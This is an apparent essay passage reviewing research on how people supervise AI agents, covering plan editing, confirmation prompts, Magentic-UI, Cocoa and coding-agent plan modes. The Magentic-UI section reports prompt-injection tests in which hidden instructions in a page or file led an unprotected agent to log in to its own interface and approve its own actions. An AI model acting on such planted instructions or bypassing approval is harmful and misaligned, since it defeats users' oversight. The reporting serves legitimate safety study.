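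Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that if the answer to a confirmation is almost always yes, users soon make "delete, yes" a single habitual gesture and stop making a decision at the second step. He also doubted that a more difficult confirmation would help, since people would concentrate on the obstacle. The browser data support this doubt for extra clicks, but retyping a publisher's name is a better obstacle because the name is what the user needs to check.

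Users need undo only after something has gone wrong. If one deletion in a hundred is a mistake, confirmation prompts interrupt the user a hundred times, while undo takes one extra action. Undo also lets people act on what they learn from seeing the result. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had volunteers search for rare objects but let them correct their previous answer. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, largely disappeared. Many of the misses had apparently been hasty responses that people recognized straight away. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that the option to correct helped much less in harder searches, where people had not noticed the object at all.

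That is also the main weakness of undo for agents. Users can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and an agent may change something where they have no reason to look, just as the Boeing flight computer deleted altitude limits that the pilots hadn't thought about. If Lena doesn't know a file is missing, she won't restore it before the backup expires.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an itinerary to the wrong person or leaking a password. Email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", but this is management by exception again, since the message goes out unless the user intervenes. When an agent works while its user is elsewhere, a confirmation prompt is still necessary before an irreversible step, despite the evidence that people answer such prompts badly. Making other actions reversible would at least reduce the number of prompts, although most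 of those that remain will still be for emails and payments with nothing wrong with them.

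## An experiment in which 248 people reviewed an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans written by a language model, which the pilots and browser users in earlier research never saw. In the experiment, 248 people supervised an agent that planned and carried out everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. Half of the plans had a flaw. People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the perfect ones, and those who could edit the plans damaged more of them than they fixed.

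### Two stages and four groups

The agent first wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps under each main step, then turned each main step into exactly one action. He and colleagues divided people into four groups, which could intervene in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

| | Agent acts alone | Person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| Editable plan | 61 people | 60 people |

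In the plan editor, people could rewrite a step, add one, delete one along with everything under it, or split a main step in two. One button listed the actions available to the agent and another reopened the editing instructions. People could not send a plan back for another attempt, which users of coding agents can usually do.

People who checked actions saw each one on a card before the agent ran it. They could let it proceed, write feedback to get a different proposal, or choose an action themselves and fill in its details. After seeing the result, they could have the agent redo the step. They could not go back and change the plan.

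A tutorial explained the format, including the rule that if a main step contains two actions, the agent may carry out only one of them. This rule is important to the results.

The participants were online crowdworkers, paid £8.10 an hour plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. The researchers recruited 347 people, then excluded those who failed attention checks and four who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Excluding these four removed some of the worst editors, so the study may slightly understate the damage that editing can do.

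### The six tasks

Each participant did all six tasks in random order.

| Task | Request | Perceived risk | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and sell 5,000 dollars for euros | High | Both exchanges in one main step |
| 2 | Check a credit card debt, repay $12,000 from savings, check upcoming bills | High | No step to look up the full card number |
| 3 | Book a TV repair for 6 pm tomorrow | High | An unnecessary last step |
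| 4 | Set a 7:30 alarm for weekdays, but move Thursday's to 8 pm | Low | Correct |
| 5 | Book a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and an evening flight back | Low | Correct |
| 6 | Plan a week in Japan and book hotels under 10,000 yen a night | Low | Correct |

The risk levels came from a pilot study in which nine people rated ten candidate tasks. All three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality.

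### How the researchers scored plans, trust and results

He et al. rated every plan from 1 to 5, including the edited ones. A plan scored 1 if it left out part of the request, and 2 if it covered the request but broke a format rule, such as the limit of one action per main step. It scored 3 if a step didn't match the action needed, 4 if details were missing or wrong, and 5 if it had everything. The original plans scored 2 for task 1, 3 for tasks 2 and 3, and 5 for the others.

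Execution accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent reached the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search, did not lower the score.

To measure calibrated trust, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person said yes to a plan rated 5, or no to a plan rated lower. A group's score is its share of calibrated answers.

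This scoring of trust is harsh in task 2. The agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without intervention, presumably because the last five digits of the card number were often enough. Someone who trusted the plan was therefore usually right about the outcome but still scored zero. Conversely, the plan in task 6 was perfect, so trusting it counted as calibrated, although the agent acting alone reached the right result only 6% of the time. Task 1 is the clearest test because the unedited plan never worked.

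### Results by task

The researchers expected editing plans to improve both trust and results. They reasoned that editing resembles debugging and might put people in a critical frame of mind. They made similar predictions for checking actions. The findings didn't consistently support any of these predictions.

| Execution accuracy | Fixed plan, agent alone | Fixed plan, actions checked | Editable plan, agent alone | Editable plan, actions checked |
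|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Task 2 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Task 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Task 4 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Task 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Task 6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ reliably, though it is a little awkward for plan previews that the lowest came from the group that could edit the plan but could not intervene while the agent carried it out.

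In task 1, the second main step was "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", with buying euros and selling dollars listed as substeps. The agent turned this step into a single action that bought the euros but didn't sell the dollars. The only fix was to edit the plan and split the step in two. People who could only check actions might notice the missing sale but couldn't add it, so their 0% doesn't measure how carefully they looked. About one in nine of those with the editor ended up with both exchanges.

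The plan for Task 3 ended with a flawed step that many people would mistake for a harmless courtesy. After booking the repair, the agent was supposed to send the user the reservation number. It had no action for this, and in the example run that the researchers published, it submitted the repair request a second time instead. Nothing in the step's wording hinted that this could happen. People could prevent the second request by deleting the step or by overriding the action when it came up, but neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results.

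### The harm done by editing good plans

The plans for tasks 4, 5 and 6 were already perfect, so no change could improve them. Average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and the group. It also fell slightly in task 3, where the plan did need a correction.

Across all four groups, the study counted 717 high-quality plans, meaning those that scored 5. Of these, 381 were in the groups with fixed plans and 336 were in the groups that could edit. The groups that could edit had started with 363 such plans. Since the 336 include any flawed plans that were repaired, people who could edit must have spoiled more plans than they fixed.

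The damage led to significantly worse results only in task 4, the alarm task. Accuracy there was 95% and 89% with a fixed plan, and 75% and 82% with an editable one. When the researchers excluded the damaged plans, accuracy in the editing groups was 94% and 88%, almost the same as without editing, so the drop came from those plans.

He and colleagues don't report which edits were harmful, but deletions may have contributed. People deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". The alarm plan looks padded to a human reader, with sub-steps such as "Get the alarm setting information" and "Confirm whether the alarm is set successfully". But the first also contained the time and the days of the week, which the agent needed to fill in its action. Someone tidying the plan could easily have removed it.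 Some participants asked for an undo button, which the editor lacked.

### When the problem appears after the plan

Task 6 is the best argument for involving people after the planning stage. The agent proposed several itineraries for Japan, then usually chose one that didn't match the request. Improving the plan could not have prevented this, because the itineraries didn't exist yet when people reviewed it.

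Checking actions raised accuracy from 6% to 23% with a fixed plan, and from 3% to 22% with an editable one. This was the clearest benefit in the experiment, but more than three quarters of the people who could have stopped the mistake still ended up with a wrong result. The action they had to approve was selecting route 1. To find the error, they had to compare that route with a long request that named seven attractions and a fixed date for one of them.

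Of the 717 cases with a high-quality plan, 235 ended in a wrong result at this stage. Most of these failures came from two kinds of error that a plan preview does not show. In about half of the 235 cases, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action.

### Trust in flawed plans

Calibrated trust was between 3% and 27% in every group for the flawed plans of tasks 1 to 3, and between 75% and 97% for the perfect plans of tasks 4 to 6. Someone who trusted every plan would score 0% on the flawed plans and 100% on the perfect ones, so the difference is not evidence of good judgement on easy tasks and bad judgement on hard ones.

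In the groups given plans they couldn't edit, the scores imply that on average about 13% of people distrusted each flawed plan, and about the same share distrusted each perfect one. Reviewers who didn't read the plans would also show no gap between the two rates. Trust isn't quite the same as approval, and people who can't change a plan have little reason to study it. But participants who could edit the plans did no better on this measure, and in task 4 they did significantly worse.

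People's trust in a plan was barely correlated with its quality (0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust was more closely related to how risky they thought the task was (−0.29), and tended to be lower when the task seemed riskier.

People became more suspicious after they saw the result. In the two groups with fixed plans, 11% and 20% distrusted the plan in task 1, while 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome after execution. A missing exchange was apparently easier to notice in a list of completed actions than in a plan that mentioned both exchanges, though about half of the participants still missed it.

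### Why people missed the flaws

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were plausible. Every plan had a clear structure and covered most of the request. Participants' comments fit this explanation. One wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

Skimming is a simpler explanation, but it seems to account for only some of the results. Some people certainly skimmed, including one who "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". But of the 121 people with editable plans, 104 changed at least one, and the group made 703 deletions, additions and splits, nearly one for every plan they saw. The 126 splits alone would have been enough for each person to fix task 1 once. People were editing the plans, but often in the wrong way. These figures don't prove that people read with care, because editing one plan in six is a low bar and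 crowdworkers who see an editor may feel obliged to use it.

The plausibility explanation also needs qualifying, because the plan for task 1 was not wrong in the ordinary sense. A human assistant with the same instructions would have bought the euros and sold the dollars. The flaw was in how the agent converted steps into actions, and a reader could find it only by remembering a rule from the tutorial. He and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear how a step would become an action, and propose showing the predicted action next to each step. Users would then have seen a single purchase beside a step that called for two exchanges.

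Other experiments help show how much plausibility matters when no hidden rule is involved. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI plans for writing tasks, along with drafts based on them. Three of the plans each contained one believable error: an inappropriate step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Anyone who understood the task could in principle spot these errors. Participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, but their feedback was still less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones.

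Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether asking participants a question about the plan would help. Some had to name an assumption behind one of the steps, while others had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed. People who named an assumption accepted the fewest flawed outputs, but they differed significantly only from those asked the "what if" question, not from those asked nothing. In the paper's adjusted analysis, the groups rank in exactly the reverse order. This looks like a labelling mistake, but it is a reason not to rely on the result.

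*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against skimming. The study recorded 36 people working with a coding agent and examined how they checked finished code, rather than plans. In 71 tasks, the code had a defect that the built-in tests didn't catch. Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of those tasks, but they fixed only 28 of the defects. They often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the problem. In one billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds, so a useful test had to include a refund.

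Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. In the planning experiment, too, experience with language models had no significant relationship with how well people judged the plans. Users may therefore need to know the subject, or at least what could go wrong in it, more than they need practice with agents.

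Even people who inspect plans can get tired of it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed 13 volunteers at an industrial research lab as they corrected plans that could contain errors. All were frequent users of language models. Ten preferred to review the plan thoroughly before running it, and the other three ran it early to see what failed. Later in the sessions, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, people began to accept plausible results without checking them.

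### More work and less confidence

The researchers measured workload with a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Checking actions increased effort and made people less satisfied with their own performance. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten minutes more than the expected half hour. That group's average accuracy was 56%, compared with 54% for the group that did neither.

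People who edited plans were also less confident about the planning, and people who checked actions were less confident about the execution. The group that could change nothing was the most confident. Calibration did not improve with the lower confidence, so people were no better at doubting the right things.

### What still applies

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper came out, so its error rates are only of historical interest. A current agent can take several actions for one step of a plan, so it would probably have made both currency exchanges. It could also often work out the time of an alarm from the original request, even if a user had deleted the time from the plan. Editing may therefore do less harm now, but the same flexibility makes it harder for a user to predict from a plan exactly what an agent will do.

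The findings about people are less dated, since they concern how readers judge fluent text. But the participants had little at stake, because the bank accounts were imaginary, the airline and the repair service were simulated, and a good plan earned five pence. Lena would probably look harder at a plan that spends her own money, and she would know which day she wanted to be in Nara without rereading the request.

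The plans were also short, with two to four main steps. A plan for a large programming job can be much longer, which makes flaws harder to find. Half the plans in this experiment were flawed. A more reliable agent would produce flawed plans less often, so its users could well overlook a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect.

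## Magentic-UI: editing the plan, approving risky actions and checking the result

Magentic-UI is an experimental agent that combines an editable plan, checkpoints during the task and a confirmation prompt before risky actions. Microsoft Research released it as open source in May 2025 so that other researchers could study how people supervise agents. It can use a web browser, write and run code, and read files. Unlike the participants in He and colleagues' experiment, its users can ask the agent to redo a plan and can change the plan after the agent starts work.

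### From a request to an accepted plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) treats the user as a member of a team of agents. A language model called the Orchestrator leads the team. It can give steps to the user as well as to three other agents, which control the browser, write code and handle files.

Suppose Lena types only "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference". The Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear enough to plan. This one isn't, so it asks her a question, perhaps about her dates and budget. It then writes a plan in plain language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out.

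Lena can use a plan editor to rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps. She can also type a comment, such as "direct flights only", or ask for a new plan. The Orchestrator keeps revising the plan and showing it to her until she accepts it. Before then, the agent only looks up information that helps it write the plan.

Writing the plan in plain language is a compromise. A plan written as a computer program could include branches and parallel steps, but many users couldn't read it. Plain-language steps are easy to read but leave out more detail. Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more during a step than its description implied. The Boeing 757 pilots had trouble noticing this kind of unexpected behavior.

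They call this stage co-planning and suggest four ways in which it could help:

- It brings misunderstandings to light early. A task can take minutes or hours, so it is much cheaper to correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts.
- The user may know something about how to do the task. If the plan is to look for a Surface laptop charger on Amazon, the user may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one.
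- The user may be better than the agent at planning in some subjects.
- The user can see what the agent intends to do and follow its progress through the steps, and so needs to watch it less closely.

The last of these is the most doubtful, since many of the good plans in He and colleagues' experiment still led to wrong results.

### Carrying out the plan

Once Lena accepts the plan, the Orchestrator repeats a short cycle. It writes a *progress ledger*, a record that answers a few questions about the task:

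1. Does the plan need to change? If so, the Orchestrator returns to planning and shows Lena a new version to approve.
2. Is the current step complete? If so, it moves to the next step, or writes a final answer if there are none left.
3. Which agent should act now, and what should it do? The Orchestrator sends that agent an instruction, and the cycle starts again.

If the hotel website is down, for example, Lena might see a new plan that uses a different site. A plan is only a forecast, and replanning partly addresses this by letting her decide again when the forecast is wrong. But the agents can work around problems within a step without returning to the Orchestrator. If an agent can't find a hotel near the venue and picks one 14 kilometres away, it may treat "Find a hotel" as complete, and Lena won't get a new plan.

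The user can interrupt at any time by pausing the agent or clicking in its browser to take control. The Orchestrator can also interrupt the user, but it is instructed to try the other agents first and to ask the user only if it is stuck or needs clarification. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule through informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt.

### The action guard

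Accepting a plan doesn't authorize every action in it. Before any action runs, a component called the action guard decides whether the user must approve it. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Lena's trip could include one of each:

- Scrolling through a list of hotels is never irreversible. The action runs immediately, and Lena sees no prompt.
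- Uploading a file is always irreversible. If the agent wants to upload her student card to get a discount, she gets a prompt, however trustworthy the website looks.
- Clicking a button may be irreversible. A second language model, the judge, looks at the proposed click and what has happened so far. It should let the agent click "Show map" but require Lena's approval for "Pay now".

The judge's instructions require approval for actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, that could affect safety, privacy or other people, or would be hard to undo. They also require approval when the judge is unsure.

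Fixed labels alone would work badly for clicks, because either every click would need Lena's approval or none would. The judge can require approval for only some clicks, but if it wrongly allows one, Lena gets no prompt that could alert her to the mistake. An unnecessary prompt is annoying, but she can see it. None of the paper's four evaluations measures how often the judge wrongly allows a click.

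Users who don't want to rely on the judge can require approval for every action, according to *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, Microsoft Research's post announcing the system. They can also list the websites the agent may visit freely, and it must ask before visiting any others.

### Safety tests

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 scenarios they designed. Some directly asked the agent to do something risky. Others used deceptive web pages, such as fake update notices, or hid instructions for the agent in a page or file. None of the attacks succeeded against the standard version.

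The team also tested a development version with the protections turned off. The deceptive pages still failed to fool the agent, but hidden instructions could make it do serious harm. In one case, the agent logged in to its own interface to approve its own actions, which would make confirmation prompts useless.

In many scenarios the agent stopped and asked for approval, which counted as a success, but the tests didn't examine whether a real person would have refused. When a tester approved a request to read a private file, the attempt still failed because the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's files or saved logins.

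The sandbox is valuable because it works even if the user approves everything. But it can't protect information that the user brings into it. To send the itinerary from her own account, Lena would have to log in to her email in the agent's browser, and the agent could then reach the rest of her mail.

### Simulated users and a benchmark

To measure the value of human help, Mozannar and colleagues used GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that can require web searches, files and code. One question asks what check digit an ID number from a plant database would have if it were an ISBN. The researchers simulated users with language models that could comment on the plan and answer the agent's requests for help. One simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agent did, while the other ran on the same model as the agent but had notes on each question, including a human-written solution.

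| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had notes | 51.9% | 10% |

On questions where the agent asked for help, it asked an average of 1.7 times with the stronger model and 1.1 times with the user who had notes. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human involvement could improve results considerably.

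The notes raised the score by 21.6 percentage points, but much of that gain could have come from answers that the simulated user supplied. If the agent gave no final answer, the simulated user gave one instead, and with the notes this happened on 18% of the 162 questions. The notes usually contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the simulated user not to reveal it and found that it revealed the answer in only 6% of tasks, but they checked only the tasks where the agent gave the final answer itself.

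Mozannar and colleagues also describe the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users get bored, skim plans and rarely have a worked solution beside them. The experiment shows that an agent can use good advice, but it does not measure how often people would provide it.

### What real users did

Twelve people who had some familiarity with agents but had never used Magentic-UI then used it for an hour each. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

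Participants liked the plans. Seven of the twelve edited them to add their own preferences, although three found that the agent didn't properly account for their changes. The system scored about 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five participants said they would like to use it frequently.

Participants had mixed opinions of the action guard. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action, so that they could tell the agent what to do instead.

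Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced a successor to Magentic-UI in May 2026. The new system still waits for approval at critical points, such as payments and logins, but its developers adjusted the model that detects these points so that it no longer blocks useful work such as filling in forms. It also plans each step as it goes, which makes it more flexible but gives users less of a plan to review at the start.

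### Errors that neither the plan nor the guard caught

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 participants. The first evidently draws on the sessions just described, since the tasks and many of the quotations match. It also counts how often the person and the agent together got the right result. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

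In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the ticket price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got to the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realized this. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

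A plan preview could hardly have prevented these errors, because the agent made its guesses after the user had accepted the plan. The action guard didn't apply either, since estimating a price is neither irreversible nor obviously harmful. Both designs mainly control an agent's actions, so they can miss mistaken assumptions like these.

The remaining safeguard was the trace, the record of the agent's steps that Magentic-UI shows next to its browser. It contained a lot of text and many screenshots, and most participants found at least some of this wordy or repetitive. The trace could also be wrong. After one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, it listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two.

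Some participants had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six appetizer recipes and considered that good enough.

The 83% failure rate (ten of twelve users) doesn't measure how often users miss errors, because some users noticed a problem but failed to fix it. All twelve were doing the same difficult task, and all worked for one large technology company. Even with a random sample of users, ten failures in twelve attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 52% and 98%.

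A study of this size is much more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. A problem that affects one user in four has a 97% chance of appearing among twelve people. The aquarium sessions are therefore good evidence that experienced users can miss a guessed price, and they show how it happens.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

The second study tested whether a shorter summary would help people check a finished task. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and linked each to highlighted screenshots:

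- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text with links to the evidence.
- A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

For Lena's trip, a specification might list "total under €900" as a requirement and "no checked luggage" as an assumption. Listing the assumption is particularly useful because nothing in the list of actions would draw her attention to luggage.

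| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People also spent longer with the specification, and they consulted the original trace more often because they found it hard to see how the pieces fitted together.

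Six participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's method seemed sensible, much as people in He and colleagues' experiment trusted plausible plans. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". An agent can follow a sensible method and still misread a page, and a summary of the method does not show that mistake.

### A better display and the same number of missed errors

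For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that marked each requirement in the specification with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking on a requirement led to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

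The paper reports accuracy as percentages, from which the counts below follow.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

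People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people no longer rejected two right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake.

The ticks may explain the extra confidence. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers gave that requirement a green tick, as an automated display might. The display therefore showed the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. By contrast, the extra information that helped people in Mercado and colleagues' vehicle experiment was always accurate.

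With so few people, even these results are uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report each difference as a multiple of the typical spread in the scores, with a 95% confidence interval. For accuracy, the difference was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made people moderately worse or much better at judging answers. People found errors faster with the display, but the interval for that difference, −1.54 to 0.12, also includes zero.

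Misplaced confidence rose by 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88 that barely excludes zero. The calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent, but they came from only 12 people, so the true uncertainty is larger. The finding is too weak to establish that ticks mislead people, but it justifies measuring confidence in future tests of such displays.

The study conditions may also have hidden a benefit. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser instead of relying on either display, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. The display might make more difference to someone who has only 30 seconds to spare.

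### Cocoa and steps that the user carries out

Some of Magentic-UI's users wanted to go back to an earlier step, change it and continue from there. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system for scientists that allows this. The plan sits inside the researcher's document, and the researcher can run one step, edit its result and revise the remaining steps before continuing. For example, if the agent searches for papers, the researcher can remove irrelevant ones and add others before the agent summarizes them.

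Interleaving planning and execution in this way suits tasks in which people don't know what they want until they see some results. It also lets them check the work in smaller pieces. Lena could correct a list of hotels before the agent used it to plan her journey from the airport, so she wouldn't have to fix both.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on questions from their own projects and compared it with a chat assistant running on the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. They edited about a third of the plan steps and deleted about 16% of the items that the agent found. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session passively inspecting results, compared with 54% with the chat assistant. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught, so the editing shows that they were engaged but not necessarily that they judged the results better.

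Cocoa's users can also assign any step to themselves, and the agent stops until they have done it. This is harder to rubber-stamp than an approval because the user has to produce something. In the 90-minute lab sessions, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more of the work for themselves, especially writing, close reading and decisions about strategy. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main new idea, because nobody had done it before and the agent couldn't be trusted with it.

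## Plan modes in coding agents

Like Cocoa, several commercial coding agents let the user settle on a plan before work begins. In their plan modes, the agent can read and propose, but it can't change anything until the user accepts its plan.

### What the agent may do while planning

A user starts plan mode in Claude Code by pressing Shift+Tab or typing "/plan" before a request. The agent then reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

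Commands are harder to control than edits because a command can read or change almost anything. By default, a second model reviews the commands that the agent runs while planning. If that review is unavailable, the user gets a permission prompt for any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

Plan mode used to rely more on the model following instructions. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) examined the program and found that the agent still had its file-editing tool while planning. As far as Ronacher could tell, only repeated written instructions stopped the agent from using the tool on the code.

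The plan was an ordinary text file. The agent had instructions to make it short enough to scan but detailed enough to carry out, to name the important files, and to leave out the alternatives it had considered. Omitting the alternatives saves reading time, but users can't compare options the way the vehicle operators in Mercado and colleagues' study could when they chose between Plan A and Plan B.

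### From a request to an accepted plan

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a training lesson, includes a sample plan for an insurance company that wants customers to see the status of their claims online. In plainer words, it reads:

- Files that change: a new status panel in the customer portal, the part of the server that will supply the status, and a file of tests.
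- Order of work: add the server part behind the existing login, build the panel, then link to it from the portal's menu.
- Risks: the claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the panel must keep saved copies of recent answers.
- Proof: tests cover the four possible states of a claim, and a screenshot matches the approved design.

Suppose Tomas, an engineer at the company, receives this plan. The lesson's advice is to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options the agent decided against. He asks about the saved copies and learns that a customer could see an hour-old status. That is too old for someone waiting for a payout, so he presses Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and limits the age of the saved copies to five minutes.

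Claude Code then offers him three choices. "Yes, and use auto mode" starts the work, with a second model reviewing the agent's riskier actions in his place. "Yes, manually approve edits" starts the work but lets him review each edit. "No, keep planning" lets him tell the agent what to change. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but at this prompt it approves the plan, so he could approve it by accident.

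### What acceptance permits

Accepting a plan in Claude Code switches the session to a different permission mode but doesn't limit the agent to the actions in the plan. Tomas's plan names three files, but in auto mode the agent can edit almost any file in the project's folder without review. It can also install packages the project already lists and push its work to the shared copy of the code. By default, the second model still blocks actions such as releasing the software to customers or permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

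Approving the same plan can therefore give the agent very different permissions. If Tomas chooses to approve edits manually, he gets many more prompts. If he started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option is replaced by one described as having no further prompts.

Cursor, another coding agent, has a similar plan mode. Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes how the agent asks clarifying questions, studies the code and writes a plan. The user can change the plan through chat or in a text file before clicking to build it. Cursor also suggests plan mode when the wording of a request points to a complex task.

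Google's agent Jules works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine. It shows the user its approach, steps and any assumptions, and the user can ask for changes by chat. But Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan. In Billings's terms, management by consent becomes management by exception when the user leaves, so a plan can be approved without anyone having read it.

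For plans that don't need a person's approval, Google added a second agent that criticizes and improves them before work starts. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. If that reduction is relative, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%.

### Why users reject 39% of plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. It took the gap as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That is plausible, but several other differences between plans and permission requests would also produce a gap.

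Users may reject plans more often than single permission requests partly because a plan contains many decisions. If a user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each permission request, the chance of rejecting at least one in 16 is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. A user who rejects 39% of plans could therefore be just as critical of the 16 prompts that might replace each plan.

Plans also tend to appear when the user is unsure what to do. Anthropic recommends them for changes that affect several files or unfamiliar code, and suggests skipping them for any change the user could describe in one sentence. More of these plans will probably need revision, however carefully people read them.

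"No, keep planning" is an ordinary way to ask for a revision. Someone who sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version has rejected two of three plans, but may not have found anything dangerous in them. If users eventually accepted a plan for every task, a 39% rejection rate would mean they sent back about two plans for every three they accepted.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, recorded what 16 developers asked for when planning two new features for a bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature in the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the other in Waypoint, a tool that shows the agent's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on each one.

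With the built-in modes, the developers sent back 21 of 39 plans, an even larger share than in Anthropic's figures. The table groups all their requests and comments by subject.

| Subject | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the plan | 11 | 17 |
| More detail | 3 | 8 |
| Layout and presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Managing the agent or session | 8 | 2 |
| What the software should do | 7 | 15 |
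| How the agent should build it | 7 | 6 |
| Tests and evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

With the built-in modes, only 20 of the 54 requests were about what the software should do, how to build it or how to test it. Another 20 were about how the plan was presented or how to manage the agent. Even a request about the software may express a preference rather than correct a mistake. For example, one developer using Waypoint wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days.

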